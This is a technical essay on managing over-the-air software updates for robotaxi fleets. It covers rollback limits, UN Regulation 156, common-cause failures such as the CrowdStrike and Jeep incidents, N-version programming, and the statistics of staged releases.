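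A signed minimum version lets a car return to an earlier release, but not to one with a known security hole. The car stores the number of the oldest release it may run and accepts any properly signed release at or above it. Only a signed instruction can raise the number, and nothing can lower it. For example, once release 41 has closed a security hole, the manufacturer sets the minimum to 41. If release 42 later drives badly, the car can go back to 41, but nobody can make it go back to 40.

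A car cannot return to releases below its minimum version, so the timing of each increase matters. If a car raised its minimum to 42 as soon as it had downloaded release 42, and that release then failed to start, the car could not run the working version in its other slot. It should therefore raise the minimum only after the new release has passed the health check, and preferably after some weeks on the road. During those weeks an attacker can still try to install the vulnerable version. If attackers are already exploiting a serious hole, the manufacturer may reasonably accept a higher risk of a failed update and raise the minimum sooner.

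A minimum version doesn't help when the newest release is faulty and the one before it is vulnerable. Suppose release 42 fixes a security flaw that let strangers unlock the doors, but also makes cars brake hard for shadows. Returning to release 41 would stop the braking but bring back the security flaw. The manufacturer can instead take the driving software from release 41, add the security fix and send the result out as release 43, which cars will accept even under a strict release counter. But engineers must build and test release 43 first, so the operator may need to restrict or halt the fleet in the meantime. Keeping security fixes separate from changes to driving behaviour makes this situation less likely.

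### A fleet with two versions

A fleet can't switch versions all at once. Some cars are carrying passengers when an update becomes available, others are short of charge or out of coverage, and a few are in the workshop. Parking every car for the same half hour would stop service for that time. Waymo's school-bus hotfix took twelve days to reach every car. Reversals add to the mix of versions in the fleet, because some cars return to the old version while others keep the new one.

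Mixed versions are harmless if each unit can work without making assumptions about the others, but they cause trouble when units rely on a shared rule. Suppose two warehouse robots meet at a gap wide enough for only one. Under the old rule, the robot travelling north goes first. Under the new one, the robot closer to the gap goes first, which saves time. If the robots have different versions, both may go or both may wait.

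| Northbound robot | Southbound robot | If the northbound robot is closer | If the southbound robot is closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | Old rule | Northbound goes | Northbound goes |
| New rule | New rule | Northbound goes | Southbound goes |
| Old rule | New rule | Northbound goes | Both go |
| New rule | Old rule | Northbound goes | Both wait |

Engineers could not find a fault in either rule by testing robots that all run the same software. But if each robot is equally likely to be the closer one, half of all meetings between a robot running the old version and one running the new version go wrong. Either both robots enter the gap, where their collision sensors should stop them nose to nose, or both wait.

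The share of meetings between robots that go wrong depends on how far the update has progressed. If robots meet at random and a tenth of them have the new rule, 18% of meetings are between a robot with the new rule and one with the old, and 9% of all meetings go wrong. The share that go wrong peaks at 25% when half the robots have the new rule, then falls.

The operator can avoid this by installing the new rule before putting it into effect. The new release contains both rules, and robots keep following the old one until every robot has the release. The operator then switches them all to the new rule at a set time. Before the switch, any robot can return to the previous release without causing a conflict. After the switch, a robot that reverts would follow the old rule while the others follow the new one, so it should stay out of service until it has the newer release again.

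Robotaxis should be less exposed to this problem than warehouse robots. They share the road with human drivers, so their makers can't assume that every other vehicle follows the same private rule. The backend is a greater concern for robotaxis, because it has to handle requests from cars on both versions until the last car has switched.

### UN Regulation 156 and ISO 24089

UN Regulation No. 156 (UN, 2021), in force since 22 January 2021, sets requirements for software updates to road vehicles in the countries that apply it. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, says the regulation's objective is to ensure that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with its type approval. The regulation doesn't apply in the United States, so it did not govern Waymo's recall updates.

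A manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning the organisation and procedures behind its updates. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check the system at any time and withdraw the certificate. Authorities also test a vehicle to see whether the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented.

ISO 24089, a 2023 engineering standard, gives manufacturers a more detailed way to organise the same work. It covers the company's procedures, the servers, the update functions in the vehicle, the preparation of each package and the campaign that delivers it. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, calls it the closest applicable standard to the UN regulation. The regulation does not itself require manufacturers to follow the standard. A proposal for the regulation's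 official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), refers to ISO 24089 for support but describes the guidance as non-mandatory.

The UN regulation requires the manufacturer to identify every initial and updated software version of an approved system, along with the relevant hardware. Before issuing an update, the manufacturer must identify the target vehicles and confirm that the update suits their last known configuration. The manufacturer must also identify other systems that depend on the updated one, which should catch the mismatch between driving and brake computers in the earlier example. It must record the configuration before and after the update.

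An identification number can represent all the software relevant to one approval. The number for UN Regulation 79, on steering, would change when a steering software update requires a new or extended approval, but not when the music player is updated. Inspectors can read the number through the vehicle's diagnostic port. The original regulation let manufacturers declare software versions instead of storing these numbers in the vehicle.

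The UN's vehicle forum has since adopted a revised version, the 01 series, by 42 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. It changes the rules on identification numbers. Under the interpretation in one working paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it requires an identification number for every approval that the manufacturer assesses when updating registered vehicles, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that another vehicle regulation's amendments from the same session took effect on 4 June 2026, so the 01 series probably has too.

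If an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or else enter a safe state. A manufacturer can therefore comply without two storage slots if a failed update leaves the vehicle safely parked. The vehicle must have enough power for the update and any recovery. If installing the update during driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle until installation has finished. When an update needs skilled work afterwards, such as recalibrating a sensor, it may proceed only with a qualified person present or in control of the process.

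The manufacturer must be able to tell the vehicle's user what an update changes, how long it will take and whether it succeeded. The UN counts a fleet manager's employee as a user, so in a robotaxi fleet this information can go to the operator's staff instead of the passenger.

The duty to restore the old version or reach a safe state applies to a "failed or interrupted update", so it does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly. The regulation requires manufacturers to verify and validate software before release, but lets them decide how long to keep an older version available and when to return the fleet to it.

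## Why one update can fail on every unit at once

An operator that installs a release on 3,000 cars also installs its mistakes on all of them. Two storage slots let each car recover from a release that won't start, but the cars still all run the same software. Engineers call the failure of several units from one shared cause a common-cause failure.

### The same average, a different risk

The beta-factor model, a simple way to describe such failures, divides each unit's probability of failure into two parts. A fraction, β, comes from causes that affect all the units together, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that affect one unit at a time, such as a loose connector. If each unit fails with probability p, any two of them both fail with probability of about βp + ((1 − β)p)².

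Suppose p, the chance that a given unit fails, is 0.001 per update, and β is the share of failures that come from a shared cause. If β is zero, two given units both fail about once in a million updates. If β is 0.1, they both fail about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often, although each unit is as reliable as before. The model is crude because it assumes a shared cause hits every unit, while a real one may hit only some.

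At one extreme, each unit in a fleet of 3,000 independently has a 0.001 chance of failing after an update. At the other, the update has a 0.001 chance of disabling every unit, and otherwise they all work.

| | Units fail independently | One update disables all |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per update | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 1.7 | 95 |
| Updates with no failure | 5% | 99.9% |
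| Failures in a very bad case | About 10 | 3,000 |

The standard deviation measures how much the number of failures typically differs from its average. It is √(3,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) for independent failures and 3,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) for the shared failure.

Real fleets have both kinds of failure. With N units, the variance in the number of failures (the standard deviation squared) is roughly Np(1 − β) + N²pβ. The shared term contains N², so it outweighs the other once β exceeds about 1 in N, or 1 in 3,000 here. The larger the fleet, the smaller the shared cause that can dominate its risk. If only 1% of each unit's failure probability is shared (β = 0.01), the standard deviation rises from 1.7 to 9.6.

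Operators plan spare cars, field crews and remote staff around the failures they expect. If failures are independent, ten spare cars and ten crews are enough for all but about three updates in 10,000. If the failure is shared, the crews have nothing to do after almost every update, but a rare one leaves them with 3,000 dead cars at once. At an hour per car, ten crews would need 300 hours, or twelve and a half days around the clock. Tripling the crews would still leave some cars in the street for four days. The spare cars would not help, because they run the same release.

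A clean record is also weak evidence that a shared failure won't happen. An operator that updates its fleet every week has a 77% chance of going five years without one. After those 260 clean updates, it can be 95% confident only that the failure probability is below about 1.1% per update, which is more than eleven times the true figure. If units failed independently, it would have seen around 780 failures by then and could estimate the rate well.

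### How units come to fail together

When units share faulty code, the timing of their failures depends on the trigger as well as the fault. Waymo's August 2025 release gave most of its fleet the same wrong priority around school buses, but the fault appeared only when a car met a bus, so the violations happened one at a time over several weeks. If starting up had triggered the fault, all of those cars would have failed within minutes.

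Some triggers affect a whole city or more at once, as the power cut in San Francisco did. A date affects every unit, so software that mishandles 29 February would fail everywhere at midnight.

Faulty maps and settings can also make a whole fleet fail at once. If a map gives a motorway ramp the wrong direction, two driving programs with no code in common may both follow it. An operator can therefore run several software versions and still have a single point of failure in the data they all read. A shared server can also be a single point of failure, and the stoppage in Wuhan may have been a failure of that kind.

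Even when an update is sound, a fleet can fail if all its units restart at the same moment. Suppose 3,000 cars restart at 3 am and each requests a 500-megabyte map from servers that can send 10 gigabits a second in total. Each car receives about 3.3 megabits a second, so after five minutes it has a quarter of the map. If its software then starts the download over, no car ever finishes. If the cars had restarted at random times over an hour, the servers would have needed only a third of their capacity.

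### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of an attack. In July 2024, one of its updates disabled Windows computers that had installed it. This is the best documented case of a faulty update from one server, and although those computers were not autonomous units, robotaxis receive data in much the same way.

CrowdStrike updates its sensor, the program it runs on each computer, in two ways. It releases new versions of the sensor, which contain code, and between releases it sends out small data files that describe patterns of behaviour for the sensor to look for. Sensor version 7.11, released in February 2024, could handle a new type of pattern. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

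This mismatch did no harm for months. The data files that CrowdStrike released in March and April had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing one. The test files had a wildcard there too. On 19 July the company released a file with a specific value to match in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st entry from a list of 20, ran past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic check had passed the file because it was written for a sensor that supplied all 21 inputs.

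CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft estimated that the file had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported. That is an average of more than 100,000 devices for each minute the file was available. The file did not affect Macs, Linux machines or Windows computers that were offline for all 78 minutes.

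Withdrawing the file kept it from reaching more machines but did not repair the ones it had crashed. CrowdStrike's driver loads early in Windows startup to catch malicious software that also starts early. A computer with the bad file on its disk could therefore load the driver, read the file and crash again each time it started. It might never run long enough to connect to the network and download the correction.

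CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update in 78 minutes, but clearing up the error took about ten days. At first people had to repair the machines by hand, and CrowdStrike introduced automated techniques on 22 July. By 24 July the number of its Windows sensors online was back to more than 97% of its level before the update, and by 29 July it was at about 99%, which is within the usual weekly variation. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the recovery rate among those that did must have been lower.

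CrowdStrike already released new sensor code in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution covered the data files, which the company describes as configuration data and not code. A customer two versions behind would still have received the bad file, and its computers would have crashed if they ran version 7.11 or later. The company has since added gradual release and customer control for these files, and the sensor now checks the length of the list before reading from it.

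The length check matters most for a fleet of vehicles because it makes a bad file harmless rather than just rarer. A robotaxi with two slots for its software but only one copy of its map could fail in the same way as the Windows machines. If the map crashes the new release, the car returns to the old release, which reads the same map and may crash too.

### The Jeep update of October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025 Jeep sent an over-the-air update to the infotainment system of its 4xe plug-in hybrids. Over the weekend some Wrangler owners reported error messages and sudden losses of power, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*. Some engines shut down on the highway. According to Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update*, other vehicles prompted the driver to shift into park and then would not shift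 back into drive, and a few would not start at all.

An infotainment update could cut a Wrangler's power because the vehicle's computers depend on each other. After the update, communication could be incomplete between the telematics module, which connects the vehicle to the network, and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor might then reset while the vehicle was moving. The manufacturer, FCA US, gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which covers 24,238 Wranglers. FCA US selected them from its records of which vehicles had received the update, and estimated that all had the defect.

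Far fewer owners are known to have lost power. By 15 October the company had 235 customer, field and service records that might relate to the problem, and NHTSA had received over 200 complaints. Even if every record and complaint concerned a different vehicle, together they would cover only about 2% of the recalled Wranglers. Many owners may not have complained, but it also seems likely that most of the vehicles had the fault without the processor resetting during a drive. FCA US knew of no accidents or injuries.

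Its safety office opened an investigation on 14 October, four days after the release and the same day NHTSA phoned about the complaints. Vehicles that lose power now and then are harder to notice than computers that crash at once, especially at a weekend.

The correction was simpler than CrowdStrike's. By the time FCA US filed the recall on 17 October, it had prevented further losses of power with what it called an update to the "backend policy", presumably a change of settings on its own servers. It was still working on a final remedy. The interim fix shows why it helps when a fault leaves the network link intact. A Jeep that lost power also had a person at the wheel to steer it to the side of the road, whereas a robotaxi would need its driving software to keep working while the drive processor restarted.

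### Programs written separately

If identical software is the weakness, an operator could have several teams independently write their own versions. In a method called N-version programming, each unit runs N of these versions on the same inputs and uses the answer that most of them give. Avizienis (1990) pointed out in *Software Fault Tolerance* that identical copies would not work, because copying a program copies its mistakes. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, at least two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

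In the 1980s, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In their experiment, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each student's program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, which differed for each student so that they would not filter out mistakes the programs had in common. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

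Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). They actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed at once.

Some students made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles themselves, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision they had to use. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same errors. Students at both universities made these errors, so separating the teams by 3,000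 miles did not prevent them.

Voting still helped a great deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a group of three on about 40. Based on the published failure counts, a group of three would have failed on about one per million if the failures had been independent. An engineer who assumed they were independent would have chosen a much better system than a single program, but would have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

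### The case for better methods

Avizienis and his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise, not proper N-version programming. Avizienis's method strictly isolates the teams and sends every question about the specification through a coordinator. It can also require the teams to use different programming languages, algorithms and tools. In an experiment at his university, six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language. Among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

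Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was the wrong test. In their own experiment, programs with seemingly unrelated faults had sometimes failed on the same input, and the flight-control team had not published the failure rates needed to check for this. The team's 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, so the six programs had less room to differ. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose researchers included one of the critics, had also found that failures were not independent.

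Each side was partly right, judging by the later experiments covered in *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995). Strict methods reduced the number of shared faults. In the NASA study, a typical group of three programs failed a quarter as often as a single program. In a later flight-control experiment with better specifications and more testing, such a group failed about a thirteenth as often. But much of that progress came from improving each program, which also helps an operator that runs only one.

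Bishop also thinks the missile problem may be close to a worst case. Its specification combines many conditions with "or", so a wrong result for one condition makes no difference whenever another condition is true. When all the other conditions are false, the mistakes in several programs become visible at once, so the programs may fail together even if their faults are unrelated. Driving software also combines many separate reasons to brake, so it could have the same property, although nobody in this dispute tested a driving program.

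### Programs written by AI

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs, have made extra versions much cheaper to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with 23 AI models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many agents, across all three languages, drew a circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle enclosing them.

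Voting by three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This is limited evidence for the benefit of diversity, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two sound partners can outvote it. Voting could not correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs had it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, nearly as many as most of the faulty programs did alone.

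A larger study found the same limit on shorter problems. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models. Combining three versions gave only 43% of the improvement it would have given if the versions had failed independently, and combining five gave 44%. When the same model wrote all the versions, the figure fell below 30%. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model. An operator that asks one AI system for three programs should therefore expect them to share many mistakes.

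### What a second version costs

Writing N programs takes roughly N times the work of writing one, and engineers then have to test and correct each program for as long as the fleet runs. For Waymo's school-bus fault, a second program might have needed its own investigation and hotfix. *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* argues that the expense is worthwhile in the long run where failures are costly. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini are more cautious in *Modelling software design diversity*. They consider it clear that diversity brings some gain in reliability, but engineers disagree on how much, and the gain is hard to evaluate for any particular system.

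Knight and Leveson describe cheaper designs with two programs instead of three. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnect if their two programs disagree by too much, which is acceptable because the crew can fly and land safely without them. On Swedish railways, a disagreement turns the signals red. A robotaxi could likewise stop when its programs disagree. However, if fog or a confusing type of road marking made them disagree in every car, the whole fleet would stop in traffic together instead of making the same driving error.

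An operator could also give different programs to different cars. Suppose half of the 3,000 cars run one program and half run another, and an update to either program has an independent 0.001 chance of disabling its half. The average is still three failures per round of updates, and the standard deviation only falls from 95 to 67. A bad update is about twice as likely, but each one disables 1,500 cars and leaves the rest in service. That trade is worthwhile if the city depends on the fleet. Splitting the fleet doesn't protect against a bad map or a failed server that both halves share, and each program runs half as many miles, so its rare faults take longer to appear.

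Few operators are likely to pay for two complete driving systems. Most can limit the damage more cheaply by updating a few cars before the rest, which briefly gives the fleet some of the same variety. Knight and Leveson expected that projects would duplicate only their most critical functions. In a robotaxi, the best candidate is the small controller that brakes the car when the driving software ignores a stop command. Another team could write it from its own specification for a fraction of the cost of a second driving system. It would also need its own update schedule, because updating it on the same night as the driving software could break both at once.

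## Releasing an update in stages

In a staged release, an operator installs an update on a few units, checks how they behave, and then moves on to larger groups. If the update has a fault that shows up in the first group, perhaps 100 cars are affected instead of 3,000. The method misses faults that rarely appear, and it keeps most of the fleet on the old software for longer, which does harm when the update is a safety fix.

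### The steps

Suppose an operator with 3,000 robotaxis has a new release ready. Engineers first run it in simulation, using invented scenes and recordings from the fleet. They then install it on test vehicles with a person at the wheel. After that, they install it on 100 cars in passenger service, then 600 more, then the rest.

Before each step, the operator writes down what it will measure, for how long, and which results will stop the release. For example, it might require the updated cars to drive for a week with no more stalls per mile than the rest of the fleet, and stop the release after any collision an updated car may have caused. If engineers chose these limits after seeing the results, they would be tempted to explain away a bad number.

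*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo employees, describes a broadly similar procedure at the company. Waymo reviews each release against preset targets for twelve criteria, including predicted collisions, compliance with traffic rules, and how often cars stop improperly or get stranded. Its Safety Board then decides how fast the release may spread through the fleet and each city, and how many miles the fleet may drive. The mileage cap limits how often a hidden fault can do harm. A single event can block a release or restrict one already on the road, and both have happened. The paper doesn't give the targets, so outsiders can't tell how strict the review is.

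Cloud companies work in similar steps but much faster. *Use staggered deployment and release strategies*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, recommends starting with a single server and then replacing at most 33% of an environment's servers at a time. Amazon itself typically waits at least an hour after the single-server stage, 12 hours after the first group of regions and two to four hours after each later group, according to a company article quoted in Graphite's *how amazon deploys code*. A full release can take four or five business days. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* also advises waiting hours or days between groups.

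Amazon's teams can also make a release wait for a number of events, such as 100 requests of a certain kind. A busy server may handle those in seconds. A robotaxi operator could wait for 100 encounters with stopped school buses, but this would take longer. If its whole fleet meets 3,000 a week, the first 100 cars to get the update will need about a week. Even 100 encounters without a mistake would show, with 95% confidence, only that the cars mishandle fewer than about 3% of them.

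### Choosing the first group

A first group can reveal a fault only if the group meets the conditions that trigger the fault. A hundred cars in Phoenix will not show how a release handles San Francisco's fog. If heavy rain accounts for 2% of the group's miles, a fault that appears only in heavy rain takes 50 times as much driving to find as one that appears at the same rate in all weather.

Favarò and colleagues use rain as an example too. Two cities can be in the same operational design domain even though one gets much more rain, so Waymo decides how many miles to allow in each. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a fleet whose manufacturer keeps updating its risk estimates with data from the cars. While all the cars drive in one city, the estimates apply only to that city, so the manufacturer has to revise them when the fleet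 expands.

The first group's hardware also matters. Waymo's flooded-road recall covered its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, according to NHTSA. A first group with only one generation would leave the release untested on the other.

The operator also needs cars to compare the first group with. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) treats the first stage as a controlled experiment that assigns users at random to the old or the new software. A robotaxi operator could choose cars at random for the update within each city and hardware generation, and compare them with similar cars on the old release, so that a storm or a street festival affects both groups.

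A bad release is least likely to cause harm on quiet streets in dry weather, but its faults are also least likely to appear there. An operator can include difficult conditions from the start and use only a few cars in them, though ten cars in a city will collect evidence ten times more slowly than 100.

### Stopping rules and false alarms

Suppose robotaxis normally stall once every 5,000 miles and a bad release doubles that rate. If 100 cars each drive 150 miles a day, they cover 15,000 miles in total, so the operator should expect three stalls a day from a good release and six from the bad one.

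These numbers are too small for a daily decision. A rule that stops the release at six or more stalls in a day catches the bad release on 55% of days and stops a good one on 8% of days. Waiting a week makes the decision much more reliable, because a rule that stops the release at 32 or more stalls in a week catches the bad one 95% of the time and stops a good one 1.5% of the time.

An operator that applies the daily rule every day for a week has a 46% chance of stopping a good release at least once. Checking only at the end of the week would reduce that chance, but it would also delay the response to an obvious failure on the first day. Sequential tests adjust the evidence they require to account for repeated checks. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes such a test at Netflix, which monitors a first group continuously and can stop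 the release automatically, while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit. It usually takes longer to detect a small difference than a single test on a fixed date would.

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic checks used by Meta, the owner of Facebook. The system compares servers that have received a change with others that have not, and most services return to the previous version when a check fails. Engineers can exempt the smallest groups from a check if there is too little data to judge. Meta has also measured how often the checks raise false alarms. It found that frequent false alarms lead people to ignore a check or ask for its removal, so it built a tool that tests a proposed rule on 30 days of past data, including known incidents.

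The false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. Two senior engineers classified 500 random failures and found only a slight undercount. But KL and colleagues don't report how many bad releases the checks missed before and after, and a check can raise fewer alarms by becoming less sensitive. They credit the system with preventing a significant number of incidents each year but give no count. The result is good evidence that a company can reduce false alarms, but weaker evidence of how much harm staging prevents.

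A false alarm during a safety fix delays the work, and if it triggers a rollback, it also returns 100 cars to the old defect. The operator can reduce this harm by setting separate thresholds for pausing and rolling back. A weak signal would pause the expansion but leave the new release on the first group, and only clear evidence of danger would trigger a rollback.

### How many miles it takes to see a fault

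Suppose a fault occurs at random at an average rate of λ times per mile. The chance that it appears at least once within M miles is

1 − exp(−λM).

For a 95% chance of finding the fault, λM must be about 3, so the cars must drive about 3/λ miles. A fault that occurs once every 10,000 miles on average takes about 30,000 miles to find. The table is calculated for cars that each drive 150 miles a day.

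| Average miles between occurrences | Miles for a 95% chance of seeing it | Days with 100 cars | Days with 950 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 million | 3 million | 200 | 21 |
| 10 million | 30 million | 2,000 | 210 |
| 100 million | 300 million | 20,000 | 2,100 |

The last two rows match the fault that made a Cruise car drag a pedestrian in 2023. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. A first group of 100 cars would need to drive for 5.5 to 55 years to have a 95% chance of such a collision. All 950 recalled cars would need seven months to almost six years. A one-week trial with 100 cars would have at most a 1% chance of revealing the fault.

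Staging therefore catches frequent faults and misses rare ones, however severe. Even a fault that leads to twelve police citations in an autumn may be too rare to show up in a small group of cars. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, so the citations over school buses came to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. If a citation were the only sign of the fault, 100 cars would need about eight months to have a 95% chance of receiving one. Engineers looking for the behaviour itself could have found it sooner, but the first event that Waymo later traced to the release happened after most of the fleet had received the update.

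The formula also assumes that engineers recognise the fault the first time it appears, but they may need to see several cases before they suspect that the release caused it.

A longer trial does not solve the problem. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that higher levels of automation would require an infeasible amount of test driving if engineers calculated the amount as they do for driver-assistance systems. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that even a company that could afford the driving once probably could not repeat it for every periodic update. That paper recommends releasing software on reasonable evidence that it will meet its safety target, then using data from the road to become more certain. This is realistic, but passengers and bystanders bear some of the remaining uncertainty.

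### What simulation and replay add

Simulation can skip the millions of uneventful miles between dangerous situations, so the number of tests needed depends on the chance of failure per encounter. If the software wrongly pulls over after one in 50 collisions with a pedestrian who is low on the ground, about 150 varied simulations of such a collision, which a computer can run in an afternoon, give a 95% chance of finding the fault.

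Engineers can also replay logged events, as they do when they check a recall remedy. Cruise told NHTSA that it spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and running simulations to find out when its fault could recur. By then the crash had happened, and Cruise knew what to look for. Before a release, an unfamiliar kind of crash may not appear in the logs or the engineers' test cases.

Waymo keeps a collection of situations with a high potential for injury and tracks how often it discovers new ones, to estimate how many it has overlooked. If most of this month's dangerous situations are new to the collection, many more are probably missing. Waymo also predicts collision rates from real collisions, near misses and simulations of how those events could have ended, and compares the rates with those of human drivers. Near misses are useful because they are more common than crashes, but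 only to the extent that they have the same causes.

Replay is also unreliable when the new software brakes earlier than the car did on the day, because the recorded driver behind it will not react and may run into it in the simulation. Engineers can replace that driver with a simulated one, but the result then depends on how well the simulated driver resembles a real one. A staged release on real roads complements simulation because the people around the first group of cars respond to what those cars do.

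### Faults that pass every stage

In May 2025 Google added a feature to a cloud service region by region, and every region passed because none ran the faulty code. That code needed a certain policy change to run, and no such change happened during the rollout, according to the incident report quoted by Willison (2025). When the change came on 12 June, the service failed.

On 29 October 2025, a change to Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which delivers web content, caused failures only after a delay. All the health checks passed, and the staged release spread the fault worldwide. It also updated the "last known good" copy, the version kept for recovery. A robotaxi operator could make the same mistake by overwriting the old release on every car after a few good days. Waiting longer between stages helps with a delayed fault, but it would have helped Google only if the trigger had occurred during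 the wait.

Other failures begin with a change that skips the stages. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, released its software in stages but sent settings changes to its whole network within seconds. Two such changes caused outages in November and December 2025, the first lasting about two hours and ten minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). The company decided to stage settings changes as it did software, and Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reported the work complete on 1 May 2026. A robotaxi operator would likewise need to stage changes to maps and operating limits.

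An operator can also lose the benefit of staging when it restarts a paused release, if too many waiting units update at once. In its *Azure status history*, Microsoft promises to stop paused updates from resuming on large numbers of network gateways at once. If a fleet operator pauses a release for a week, the cars still waiting for it should likewise get it in groups.

Some faults will get through a staged release, so monitoring has to continue after the last car has the update. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes BMW's approach for its customers' cars, in which a dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in the fleet. Such a team has data from all the miles the fleet drives, so it will find a rare fault sooner than monitoring any first group of cars would, but only after the fault has reached every car.

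### When waiting does more harm

While a company tests a safety fix on 100 cars, the other 2,900 in its fleet still have the defect. Waymo installed its school-bus hotfix over 12 days in November 2025. If it updated the cars at an even pace, on average half of them still had the old software during that time. At that autumn's rate of about 1.7 citations a week, the delay would lead to roughly one and a half more citations than updating every car on the first day.

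To decide whether to wait another day before expanding a release, an operator can compare two quantities. The cost of waiting is h, the harm per day that the fix would prevent across the fleet. The benefit depends on p, the probability that the release contains a serious new fault, on r, the chance that the first group reveals the fault that day if it exists, and on H, the harm that the fault would do across the fleet before the operator noticed and removed it. Waiting is worthwhile while

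h < p × r × H.

Suppose a new release has a 2% chance of containing a fault that causes one dangerous event per 100,000 miles. The fleet of 3,000 cars drives 450,000 miles a day, so the fault would cause 4.5 of these events a day. If the operator needs four days to notice and reverse the release, H is 18 events. The first group drives 15,000 miles a day, which gives a 14% chance each day of revealing the fault if it is present. Waiting one day therefore prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.14 × 18, or about 0.05, dangerous events.

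| | Urgent fix | Routine update |
|---|---|---|
| What it prevents | Two dangerous events a day | One dangerous event in 200 days |
| Cost of waiting a day (h) | 2 events | 0.005 events |
| Benefit of waiting the first day | 0.05 events | 0.05 events |
| Decision | Release to all cars now | Wait, and expand after about 16 clean days |

Waiting causes 40 times as much harm as it prevents in the urgent case, but in the routine case it at first prevents ten times as much as it causes. Each day without problems lowers p, the probability that the release is bad, and after about 16 days waiting causes more harm than it prevents.

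Even an urgent fix should usually run on a few cars for an hour before it goes to the rest. In the example, that delay adds fewer than 0.1 expected dangerous events, and the trial would reveal a release that disables every car at startup, as CrowdStrike's faulty file disabled computers. The right length for a stage depends on how quickly the faults it is meant to catch would appear.

The rule also shows why fear of a very rare fault is a poor reason for a long trial. If a fault causes one serious collision every 10 million miles, a trial of 100 cars has only a 0.15% chance of revealing it each day. If there is a 2% chance that the fault exists, and the operator would remove it after one collision, each day of waiting prevents an average of 0.00003 serious collisions. An update that prevents one serious collision across the fleet every ten years would prevent about nine times as many per day.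 Engineers have to look for such rare faults in simulation instead.

The values of p and H are guesses for any real release, but their exact values matter less when the two sides differ by a factor of 40 than when they are close. An operator can estimate p by counting how many of its past releases needed a rollback or a hotfix. It should count a complete rewrite of the braking software separately from a small correction. If most of its hotfixes were rushed, it should use their record to estimate p for the next urgent fix, and that record may be worse than the average.

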